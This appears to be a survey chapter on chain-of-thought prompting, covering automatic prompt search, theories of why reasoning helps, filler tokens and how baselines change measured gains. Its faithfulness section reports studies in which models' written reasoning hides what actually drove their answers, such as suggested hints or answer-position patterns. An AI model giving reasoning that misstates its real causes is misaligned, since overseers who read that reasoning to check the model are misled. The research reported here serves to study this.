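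There is little reason to credit the deep breath itself, since another search found "Break this down.", which scored 79.9% on PaLM 2-L, only about four questions fewer. The scores don't closely follow the meaning of the phrases. On the same model, "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored only 49.4%, even though it combines that phrase with "Let's think step by step.", which scored 71.8%. Kojima and colleagues' experiment shows that a phrase should lead into reasoning, but finding the best such phrase for a given model requires testing.

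On BIG-Bench Hard, OPRO searched for a separate instruction for each task. Its instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. Many of them described how to do the task, which gave the model more information than a general trigger phrase does. Wording still affected accuracy. In a task about when a person could have visited a place, three similar descriptions of the procedure scored 42%, 54% and 72% on the training examples, while text-bison scored 64% without any instruction.

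### GEPA: learning from mistakes

A score tells the model how well a prompt did but not what went wrong. GEPA, which *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) lists after APE and OPRO in its account of automatic prompt search, also uses the model's reasoning and written feedback on its answers. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe these steps:

1. The search starts with a simple prompt and two sets of training examples, one for feedback and one for comparing prompts.
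2. A program picks a prompt from those found so far. It considers prompts that have the best score on at least one comparison example, and favours those that lead on many.
3. The target model tries a few feedback examples with this prompt. The program records its reasoning, its answers, the scores and any comments from the grading software, such as an error message from a failed computer program.
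4. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, the program tests it on the comparison set and keeps it.
6. The search repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, then returns the prompt with the best average score.

Step 2 keeps a prompt that solves one unusual problem, even if its average score is low, because its instructions may be useful in a later version. When Agrawal and colleagues instead always rewrote the prompt with the best average score, the gain on four tests with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

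With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score on six tests from 53.0% to 65.2%. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition for high school students, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 59.3%. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to three problems.

The resulting prompts are much longer and more specific than "Let's think step by step". One search began with the line "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." and ended with about a page of instructions for writing a follow-up search query. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region. Such advice is useful only for this task, but it can also help other models. Prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0%.

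Sumers and colleagues count automatic prompt search as a form of learning because it changes a template that later calls will use. In the terms of a production system, the search rewrites the production, or rule, that pre-processes the input.

The same search can also make a prompt worse. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmless additions that would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the 2025 AIME. It added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a short instruction on how to format the answer, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the instruction instead of replacing it with a number. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model could still solve the problems, much as the 12.7% on StrategyQA was a poor measure of what text-davinci-002 knew.

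## Why written reasoning changes the answer

Written reasoning often improves a model's answer, but only when it comes before the answer. The steps contain no information about the problem that the model didn't already have, so the improvement needs explaining. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, each with its own prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Writing steps allows more computation in sequence | Reasoning helps most when each step depends on the last, and meaningless text can't replace it there |
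| Writing brings relevant knowledge into the text | Reasoning helps when the model knows a fact but doesn't use it in a direct answer |
| The model imitates the format of the demonstrations | Demonstrations with wrong reasoning work about as well as correct ones |
| Written steps link facts that rarely appeared together in training | Reasoning adds little when the facts often appeared together |

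More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, imitation could explain why a model starts writing steps, and extra computation could explain why the steps help.

### One pass or many

A transformer computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position combines the results that the layer below computed for it and for earlier positions. A step that needs another step's result must therefore happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. A longer question gives the model more positions to work on in parallel, but no more layers. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token joins the input for another pass through all the layers.

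The coin-tracking test by Wei and colleagues shows the difference. In an invented case, a coin starts heads up, four people in turn flip it or leave it alone, and the model writes down the coin's state after each one:

| Person | Action | State written down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Flips | Tails |
| Ben | Doesn't flip | Tails |
| Carl | Flips | Heads |
| Dina | Flips | Tails |

To write each line of reasoning, the model needs only the previous line and one action. Without these lines, it has to combine all four actions in a single pass.

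A model can track a coin with a shortcut, by counting the flips and checking whether the number is odd. It can add up many positions at once, so one pass is enough if its internal numbers are precise enough to hold the count. No such shortcut is known for tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, because the order of the rearrangements matters. The ball-swapping task in BIG-Bench Hard is a short version of this problem.

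### What the theorems prove

Several theorems make this argument precise. They use TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Feng and colleagues then showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a particular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave a general result, which depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

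| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known example of a problem where the steps help |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the coin and the five objects |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

To prove that written steps add this power, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it generates. The construction assumes numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, an idealized form of attention, and a slightly modified way of normalizing values between layers. The claim that about n steps can solve problems that no single pass can solve depends on the widely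 believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed fixed precision instead, which is closer to real models, whose numbers have 16 or 32 bits. They proved that such a transformer can't solve the coin problem in one pass once the series of flips is long enough. If it writes T steps, it can compute anything that a circuit with T logic gates can. In the proof, each token is the output of one gate, and attention looks up that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens. The theorem allows a different set of weights for every input length, and vectors that grow with the logarithm of that length. The five-object problem is also impossible in one pass at fixed precision. If the conjecture holds, it is still impossible at the growing precision that makes the coin problem possible.

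Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on these problems. On rearrangements of five objects, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing, while models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement solved the task. The researchers then trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements without feeding them back into the input, to check whether the arrangements helped only as extra training data. These models didn't learn to solve the task well, so feeding the arrangements back was essential.

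A theorem about what a transformer can express shows only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't show that training finds them, or that a model fails without written steps because it has too few layers. The theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, while GSM8K problems take at most eight steps. Without written reasoning, LaMDA did no better than guessing on short coin problems, yet Li and colleagues found that even a one-layer transformer can learn to tell whether a count is odd. LaMDA's failure therefore reflects what it had learned more than any limit on what a transformer can compute.

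### Facts that rarely appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) looked for an explanation in the training data. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" A Wikipedia page about France names its capital, and the page about Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages directly connect France with its capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has seen often.

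In general, suppose that a model knows A and has to predict C, and that A affects C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. With invented numbers, suppose that B is true with probability 0.9 given A, and that C is true with probability 0.8 if B is true and 0.1 if it is false. The correct answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that has never seen A and C together may instead give the overall frequency of C, whatever A is.

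To test this, Prystawski and colleagues created ten artificial worlds, each with 100 binary variables, some of which influenced others. For each world they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples. Each sample contained only a few variables that were close to one another in the network of influences, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together. They then asked each model for the probability of one variable's value in such a pair given the other's. The model answered either directly or after generating other variables and their values.

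The model's estimates were significantly more accurate when it generated other variables first, even though it chose those variables itself. Irrelevant variables chosen by the researchers did not help, so the benefit didn't come from longer text alone. Generating variables first made little difference when the training samples contained nearly all the variables. It also helped little when the variables in each sample came from unrelated parts of the network, because the model hadn't learned reliable connections to link. When the model was trained on samples of neighbouring variables, its direct answers were almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together.

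Prystawski and colleagues also proved that intermediate steps reduce error in a simple case, where the variables form a chain and the model is trained only on neighbouring pairs. Their account explains why reasoning can help with questions that need only two or three steps, which the theorems about circuits do not explain. But they tested it only in small artificial worlds, and they note that it applies better to a trigger phrase than to demonstrations that contain reasoning.

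*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) presents this account as compatible with the idea that reasoning retrieves knowledge, since stating that Paris is the capital of France both retrieves a fact and provides a link. Wei and colleagues' test, which placed the reasoning after the answer, is evidence only against the view that the demonstrations themselves activate knowledge. Writing a fact down before using it could still help.

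### Demonstrations with invalid reasoning

If models only imitate a format, the reasoning in the demonstrations could be wrong without doing much harm. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in every demonstration so that it no longer justified the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, which leaves 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts a 6 that appears nowhere in the problem, which also gives 39.

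One study tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, 125 questions that require combining facts, such as who someone's grandchild was. It also tried prompts in which the parts of the reasoning were in random order, or in which the reasoning used different numbers and situations from those in the question.

| Demonstrations contain | GSM8K (% correct) | Bamboogle (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
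| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning in random order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Reasoning unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

On GSM8K, demonstrations with invalid reasoning produced 73% of the gain that valid ones did. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly learned to reason in training, and that the demonstrations get it to write ordered steps about the question. Validity still mattered somewhat. In 134 of the 196 cases where only one of the two prompts led to the right answer, it was the prompt with valid reasoning.

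This supports the view that demonstrations help by giving the model something to imitate, but it doesn't show that the model's own reasoning can be invalid. When the model reached the correct answer after invalid demonstrations, its steps were almost always sound. Imitation also doesn't explain why writing those steps improves the answer.

Reasoning models can copy too much from a demonstration. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model asked to form a number divisible by 22 from the digits 1 to 8. A demonstration used the same digits in a different puzzle, and the model copied the idea of splitting them into two groups with sums of about 18, ignoring what divisibility by 22 requires.

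### Dots in place of reasoning

When Wei and colleagues had models write dots instead of reasoning, accuracy didn't improve, but later experiments show that such filler can sometimes help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer with 34 million parameters to solve a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of digit groups, the model must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three groups qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

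With 12 groups of three digits, models that answered immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, while a model that processed a row of dots before answering reached 100%. The dots can help because the model does a separate computation at each position in every layer. It can add 05 and 75 at one dot and 05 and 22 at another, then check all these sums for a matching third group in the next layer.

The model learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of its training examples contained written solutions that listed the sums of pairs, each of which the model could compute independently. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Training on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach the model to use dots either. Ordinary reasoning usually has such dependent steps, which may explain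 why earlier language models didn't benefit from filler.

Some newer models do benefit, without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two models with 671 billion and a trillion parameters. They put dots, counting or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer, and included five demonstrations with the same kind of filler. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

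| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the atomic numbers of two elements, or similar facts | 21.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Give the last letter of a state's capital, or similar | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve a system of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Filler before the question didn't help, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results inside the model at the filler positions. In the addition task, the two facts appeared first and their sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, it had often retrieved both facts but not added them. Replacing the internal values at the filler positions with those from another question pushed the model towards that question's answer.

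So the failure of dots in 2022 was specific to those models and tasks rather than general to transformers. Too few dots can't fully explain it, since Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that filler as long as the longest chain of thought brought no improvement in a 175-billion-parameter model. Even recent large models don't always benefit. Qwen 3 with 480 billion parameters gained 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

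Filler is still not equivalent to written reasoning. It adds positions but no layers, so a transformer stays within TC⁰ even with a long row of dots. Brauer and colleagues saw a similar contrast inside DeepSeek V3. With dots, the intermediate results resembled those of an ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, whereas with written reasoning each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

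### Altering the reasoning

It is easy to confuse the claim that written reasoning improves accuracy with the claim that it reports what caused the answer. A written solution could help a model without mentioning everything that influenced the answer, or it could describe a sound method that the model didn't need to write down. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer.

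Lanham and colleagues tested whether a 175-billion-parameter assistant model used its written reasoning to reach its answers. They generated 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, cut each chain off after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer at each point. If that answer matched the one given after the full chain, the remaining sentences had made no difference. The last column of the table shows roughly the average share of answers that changed when the chain was cut short.

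| Test | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with reasoning (%) | Dependence on the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three science tests, including ARC Easy. Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only 1 point, so it must have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected.

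The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Across the tests, the mistakes changed answers most often on AQuA and LogiQA and least often on ARC Easy. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the benefit comes from the reasoning's content, not from information hidden in the wording.

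Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. When adding numbers, models also relied less on their reasoning if they were larger or the sums were easier. A model that can already answer a question directly depends less on the steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also injects errors into reasoning, concludes that task difficulty determines how much the text affects the answer.

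These tests can show that a model's answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning, but they can't establish that the reasoning is faithful. Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, and they acknowledged that they might have missed other ways the reasoning could be misleading.

### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a known influence on its answer. They reordered the options in multiple-choice demonstrations so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy dropped significantly. The written reasoning supported the wrong option on other grounds and didn't mention the pattern in the demonstrations.

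In such a case, the written argument may well affect the answer, but it omits the reason the model argued for (A). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues mainly tested whether reasoning was necessary, while Turpin and colleagues showed that it could be incomplete.

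Training a model to reason hasn't solved this problem. Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding hints such as "the answer is C" to their prompts (*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that the models usually chose the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other comparisons have found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one such study, which covered three models, including R1, but notes that the study used only one type of hint and one benchmark.

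*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. A solution might correctly describe the calculation that produced the answer but omit what made the model favour it. But the omitted hint is the important part for someone checking whether a model has been influenced improperly.

There is also evidence of unfaithful reasoning without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that models sometimes make a mistake in a written math solution and still reach the correct answer without correcting the mistake in the text. The answer must then depend on computation that the text doesn't show. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer, as well as evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful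 when the model needs it to solve the problem. Written steps are therefore more informative about a hard calculation than about an easy question the model could have answered without them.

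## What the gain is measured against

Researchers measure the gain from chain-of-thought prompting in percentage points, by subtracting a model's accuracy without it (the baseline) from its accuracy with it. In the experiments of 2022, a model that saw only bare answers in its demonstrations usually gave a bare answer too. Many later models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so their baseline already includes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

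### Requested and forced answers

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two baselines. In the requested baseline, the evaluator asks for only the answer, but the model may still write more. In the forced baseline, the evaluator writes the opening of the model's answer and stops the model after a few more words.

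In one of their questions, Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 but can't remember how, and the model must say what number to multiply 10 by instead. The correct answer is 3/2. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters responded as follows:

| Condition | What the evaluator added | What the model wrote | Tokens | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step." | A restatement of the problem, working and the answer | 218 | 3/2 |
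| Requested baseline | "Give only the final answer, without any working." | The rule for dividing by a fraction, then the answer | 84 | 3/2 |
| Forced baseline | The same request and the opening of an answer box | The contents of the box | 12 | 10 × 3/2 |

The forced answer is wrong because the correct answer is only the number to multiply by. On this question, chain-of-thought prompting turns the forced answer from wrong to right, but it doesn't improve on the requested answer, which also came after reasoning.

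If D is the request for a bare answer, B the opening of the box and R any reasoning, the production sequences are

Requested: Q → Q D ⇝ Q D A, or Q D R A if the model reasons anyway

Forced: Q → Q D B ⇝ Q D B A

Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four had constrained the direct answer. In the others, nothing stopped the model from reasoning. Some researchers had noticed the problem early. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that ChatGPT models wrote out their reasoning on puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. To prevent this, the study added a suffix to the prompt that asked for the shortest possible answer without an explanation.

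Such requests often fail, depending on the kind of answer a question needs. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting. One question was about a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The researchers told the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to answer without any reasoning. When they asked whether the area was 50, it wrote only "yes", and when they gave it four options, it wrote only "C". Without options, it derived the width and the length before giving the area. A language model that judged the responses found the same pattern across the tests:

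| Kind of answer | Responses with reasoning, mode off (%) | The same, told not to reason (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open | 99.7 | 62.0 |

On open questions, telling models not to reason also lowered accuracy by about 15 points in those whose reasoning mode was fully off. Lei and colleagues then wrote the start of the answer for four of the models, and average accuracy on open questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. They did not cut these responses short, but they scored only the first answer box because some models reasoned inside it or corrected themselves after it.

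### How the baseline changes the gain

Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters from five families. The models answered questions from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500 (a selection of competition problems). Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, and any reasoning mode was off. In the forced baseline, a model could add at most 16 tokens. The researchers called a requested answer long if it exceeded this limit, and w is the share of a model's requested answers that were long.

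On average, w was 43% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Across individual models, it ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, since many long answers just restated the question. A language model that read a sample of the answers found a reasoning step in 68% of the long ones on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones.

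Long answers were also more accurate. When models answered MATH-500 questions at length, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when the researchers forced an answer to the same questions and 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. Requested answers that were short were right 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to those questions.

The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. They tested it on 398 questions from MATH-500 and 100 from each of the other benchmarks.

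| Test | Long requested answers (%) | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 79 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K | 76 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 8.0 | 16.2 |

Qwen4-Max's forced answers show that it depends on written reasoning in math considerably more than its requested answers suggest, which make that dependence appear small. The forced answers also show that it usually reasons without being prompted. All 80 of its long math answers in the sample contained a reasoning step.

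If every model reasoned equally often, the requested baseline would shrink all gains by a similar proportion, and a ranking of models by gain would stay much the same. But w differs so much that the ranking changes. Here are two invented models whose long answers are as accurate as their chain-of-thought answers and whose short answers are as accurate as their forced ones:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
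| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with chain of thought | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy of forced answers | 20 | 45 |
| Share of requested answers with reasoning | 0.75 | 0 |
| Accuracy of requested answers | 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 | 45 |
| Gain over forced answers | 60 | 35 |
| Gain over requested answers | 15 | 35 |

Model 1 gains more by one measure and model 2 by the other. Among the 29 real models, changing the baseline reversed the order of about one pair in five (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Only some of these reversals involved nearly equal gains. In 314 of the MATH-500 pairs, the two models' gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, but the order still reversed in 50 of these. Changing the template instead reversed only 4 to 8% of pairs.

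The wording of the request also matters. When the GSM8K prompt did not mention showing working, every requested answer ran long, and changing the baseline reversed about half of the pairs. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers still ran long, and 16.3% of pairs reversed. The accuracy of forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six wordings tested.

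Six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, produced similar results. The two baselines gave conflicting results for 9 of the 45 pairwise comparisons of these models on the three benchmarks. Size did not predict how often the models reasoned. On GSM8K, w was 41% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and close to 0% for the largest Mistral model.

### Correcting for spontaneous reasoning

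The calculation for the invented models leads to a general correction. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, F its accuracy with forced answers and R its accuracy with requested answers. If long requested answers are as accurate as C and short ones as accurate as F, then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

and therefore

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

So multiplying the gain over forced answers by 1 − w gives an estimate of the gain over requested answers. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the estimate is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, and the measured gain was 2.7 points.

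The correction needs only the lengths of the answers, and on math questions Ariel and colleagues could estimate w well from 50 of them. On MATH-500, the gain over forced answers put 84 of 406 pairs in a different order from the gain over requested answers. The correction reduced this number to 24 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. The assumption behind the formula holds only roughly, because long requested answers were less accurate than chain-of-thought answers to the same questions.

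The correction failed on HotpotQA, a test of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Ariel and colleagues had saved this benchmark until they finished their other analyses. The baselines put 84 pairs of models in the wrong order, and with the correction the number was 88. Answers on HotpotQA are often long names, so a long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. Only 20% of answers over 16 tokens did. Raising the limit to 64 tokens didn't help, because it missed most of the answers with reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting also made little difference on this test, so small errors could change the order of two models.

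Neither forced nor requested answers provide a baseline that isolates the effect of reasoning. Forcing an answer means starting the model's reply, which can change the reply in ways unrelated to reasoning. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters scored 51.2% on GSM8K with forced answers and 40.2% with requested ones, even though it almost never gave long answers.

Which baseline is more useful depends on the purpose. A team that plans to ask its models for bare answers needs to know how much chain-of-thought prompting would improve on those answers. Suppose such a team can use chain-of-thought prompting on only a third of its models. Ariel and colleagues calculated that, on MATH-500, choosing those models by their gains over forced answers would lose 13.1 points of accuracy per chosen model compared with choosing them by their gains over requested answers. For a team that doesn't know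 how it will use its models, they suggest testing half of the questions with each baseline.

### Solved examples that suppress reasoning

The choice of baseline also changed the apparent effect of few-shot prompting. Ariel and colleagues tested GSM8K problems with and without five example questions that had answers but no reasoning. The examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when the researchers requested answers in both conditions, but raised it by 2.87 points when they forced answers in both.

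The demonstrations showed bare answers, and the models imitated them. The share of long requested answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Suppose that a model gets 25% of questions right when it answers briefly and 50% when it reasons, and that demonstrations raise the first figure to 28%. With rounded shares of long answers, its accuracy on request would be

Without demonstrations: 0.56 × 25 + 0.44 × 50 = 36.0

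With demonstrations: 0.96 × 28 + 0.04 × 50 = 28.9

The demonstrations improve the model's brief answers by 3 points but lower its overall accuracy by 7, because it drops most of its reasoning. In the actual data, the measured effect tended to change direction for the models whose w fell most.

On BIG-Bench Hard, demonstrations seemed to raise accuracy by 21.7 points, but most of this gain came from putting answers in the expected format. When the researchers also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, the gain was only 1.4 points.

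A finding that demonstrations hurt a newer model's performance is hard to interpret without knowing whether the demonstrations made the model reason less. DeepSeek stated that few-shot prompting degrades R1's performance but did not say whether it also made R1 reason less.

### Who gains, and on which tasks

Wei et al. and Kojima et al. reported that larger models gain more from written reasoning. Ariel et al. retested this on eight series of models, each with models of different sizes from one developer. The table shows how many series had a gain that rose with model size.

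| Test | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 4 | 3 |
| MATH-500 | 7 | 4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 | 8 |

The claim is therefore uncertain for math in this group of models, whichever baseline is used. The choice of baseline matters more when models are compared by accuracy instead of size. On MATH-500, a model whose forced answers were 1 point more accurate than another's tended to gain about 1.07 points more from chain-of-thought prompting. With requested answers, the difference was only 0.03 points. Strong models seemed to have no advantage in using written reasoning under the requested baseline because they were already using it in their baseline answers.

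The claim that reasoning helps mainly with math and logic has held up better. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting produced average gains of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without it. In the paper's own tests on MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or response contained an equals sign.

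Those averages use the baselines of the original papers, so spontaneous reasoning in the baseline answers could have hidden some gains on other tasks. In their own experiments, the researchers reduced this risk by checking that direct answers came early in the response. Ariel and colleagues also found the same pattern with both baselines. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain was 14.5 points larger on symbolic tasks than on language tasks when direct answers were requested, and 18.2 points larger when they were forced.

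*To CoT or not to CoT?* also examined whether chain-of-thought prompting helps more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but this overstates the number by 20%. A model has to plan the calculation, 48 / 1.2, and then carry it out to get 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short computer program. On many tests, models that answered straight after the plan got only a small part of the usual gain, while models that worked through the plan in writing got much more. Running the program usually worked best. Written reasoning therefore seems to help mostly with carrying out steps, which would explain why it does little for questions without a calculation.

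### Tasks where reasoning hurts

Models do worse on some tasks when they reason step by step. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for examples among tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In one task, learning an artificial grammar, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Half of the new strings broke the rules by a single letter.

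| Model | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |

Liu and colleagues also report a drop of 36.3 points for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. They couldn't turn off its reasoning, so they compared its 57.7% with GPT-4o's 94.0% on the same 440 problems. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points with reasoning is better evidence that reasoning does harm, because both scores come from the same model.

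The baseline in this test came from asking models to answer directly. If some models reasoned anyway, their baseline scores would already include some of the harm from reasoning, and the true loss would be larger than the measured one. This might explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss, but it could also be less affected by reasoning.

Reasoning also hurt all six models that Liu and colleagues tested on recognizing faces, where a description in words leaves out details that distinguish similar people. In a third task, reasoning made models take up to 331% more rounds to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. Reasoning did not consistently hurt the models on three other tasks that are harder for people who think aloud, and it usually helped them on one of these, spotting a contradiction between statements. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because models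 know formal logic from their training, while most of the people in the original study did not. Tasks where thinking aloud hurts people are thus a useful but unreliable guide to where reasoning will hurt a model.

Later studies have found mixed effects within a single type of task. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helped models with commonsense questions about social intentions but hurt them on some questions about physics and ambiguous wording, where their first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often on questions about what other people believe when their reasoning was longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, which suggests that the length itself caused some of them. Part of the correlation could also arise because models write more about harder questions, as they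 did in the tests by Ariel and colleagues.

### What a request to reason still adds

Comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't is different from comparing a prompt that asks for reasoning with one that doesn't, though both can seem to measure the value of reasoning. If the model reasons under both prompts, the second comparison may show almost no difference, however useful the reasoning is.

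Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 difficult science questions, 25 times each. They compared the prompt "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking". Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 4.4 for GPT-4o mini, a gain that was not statistically significant. Without either instruction, the models usually wrote brief reasoning.

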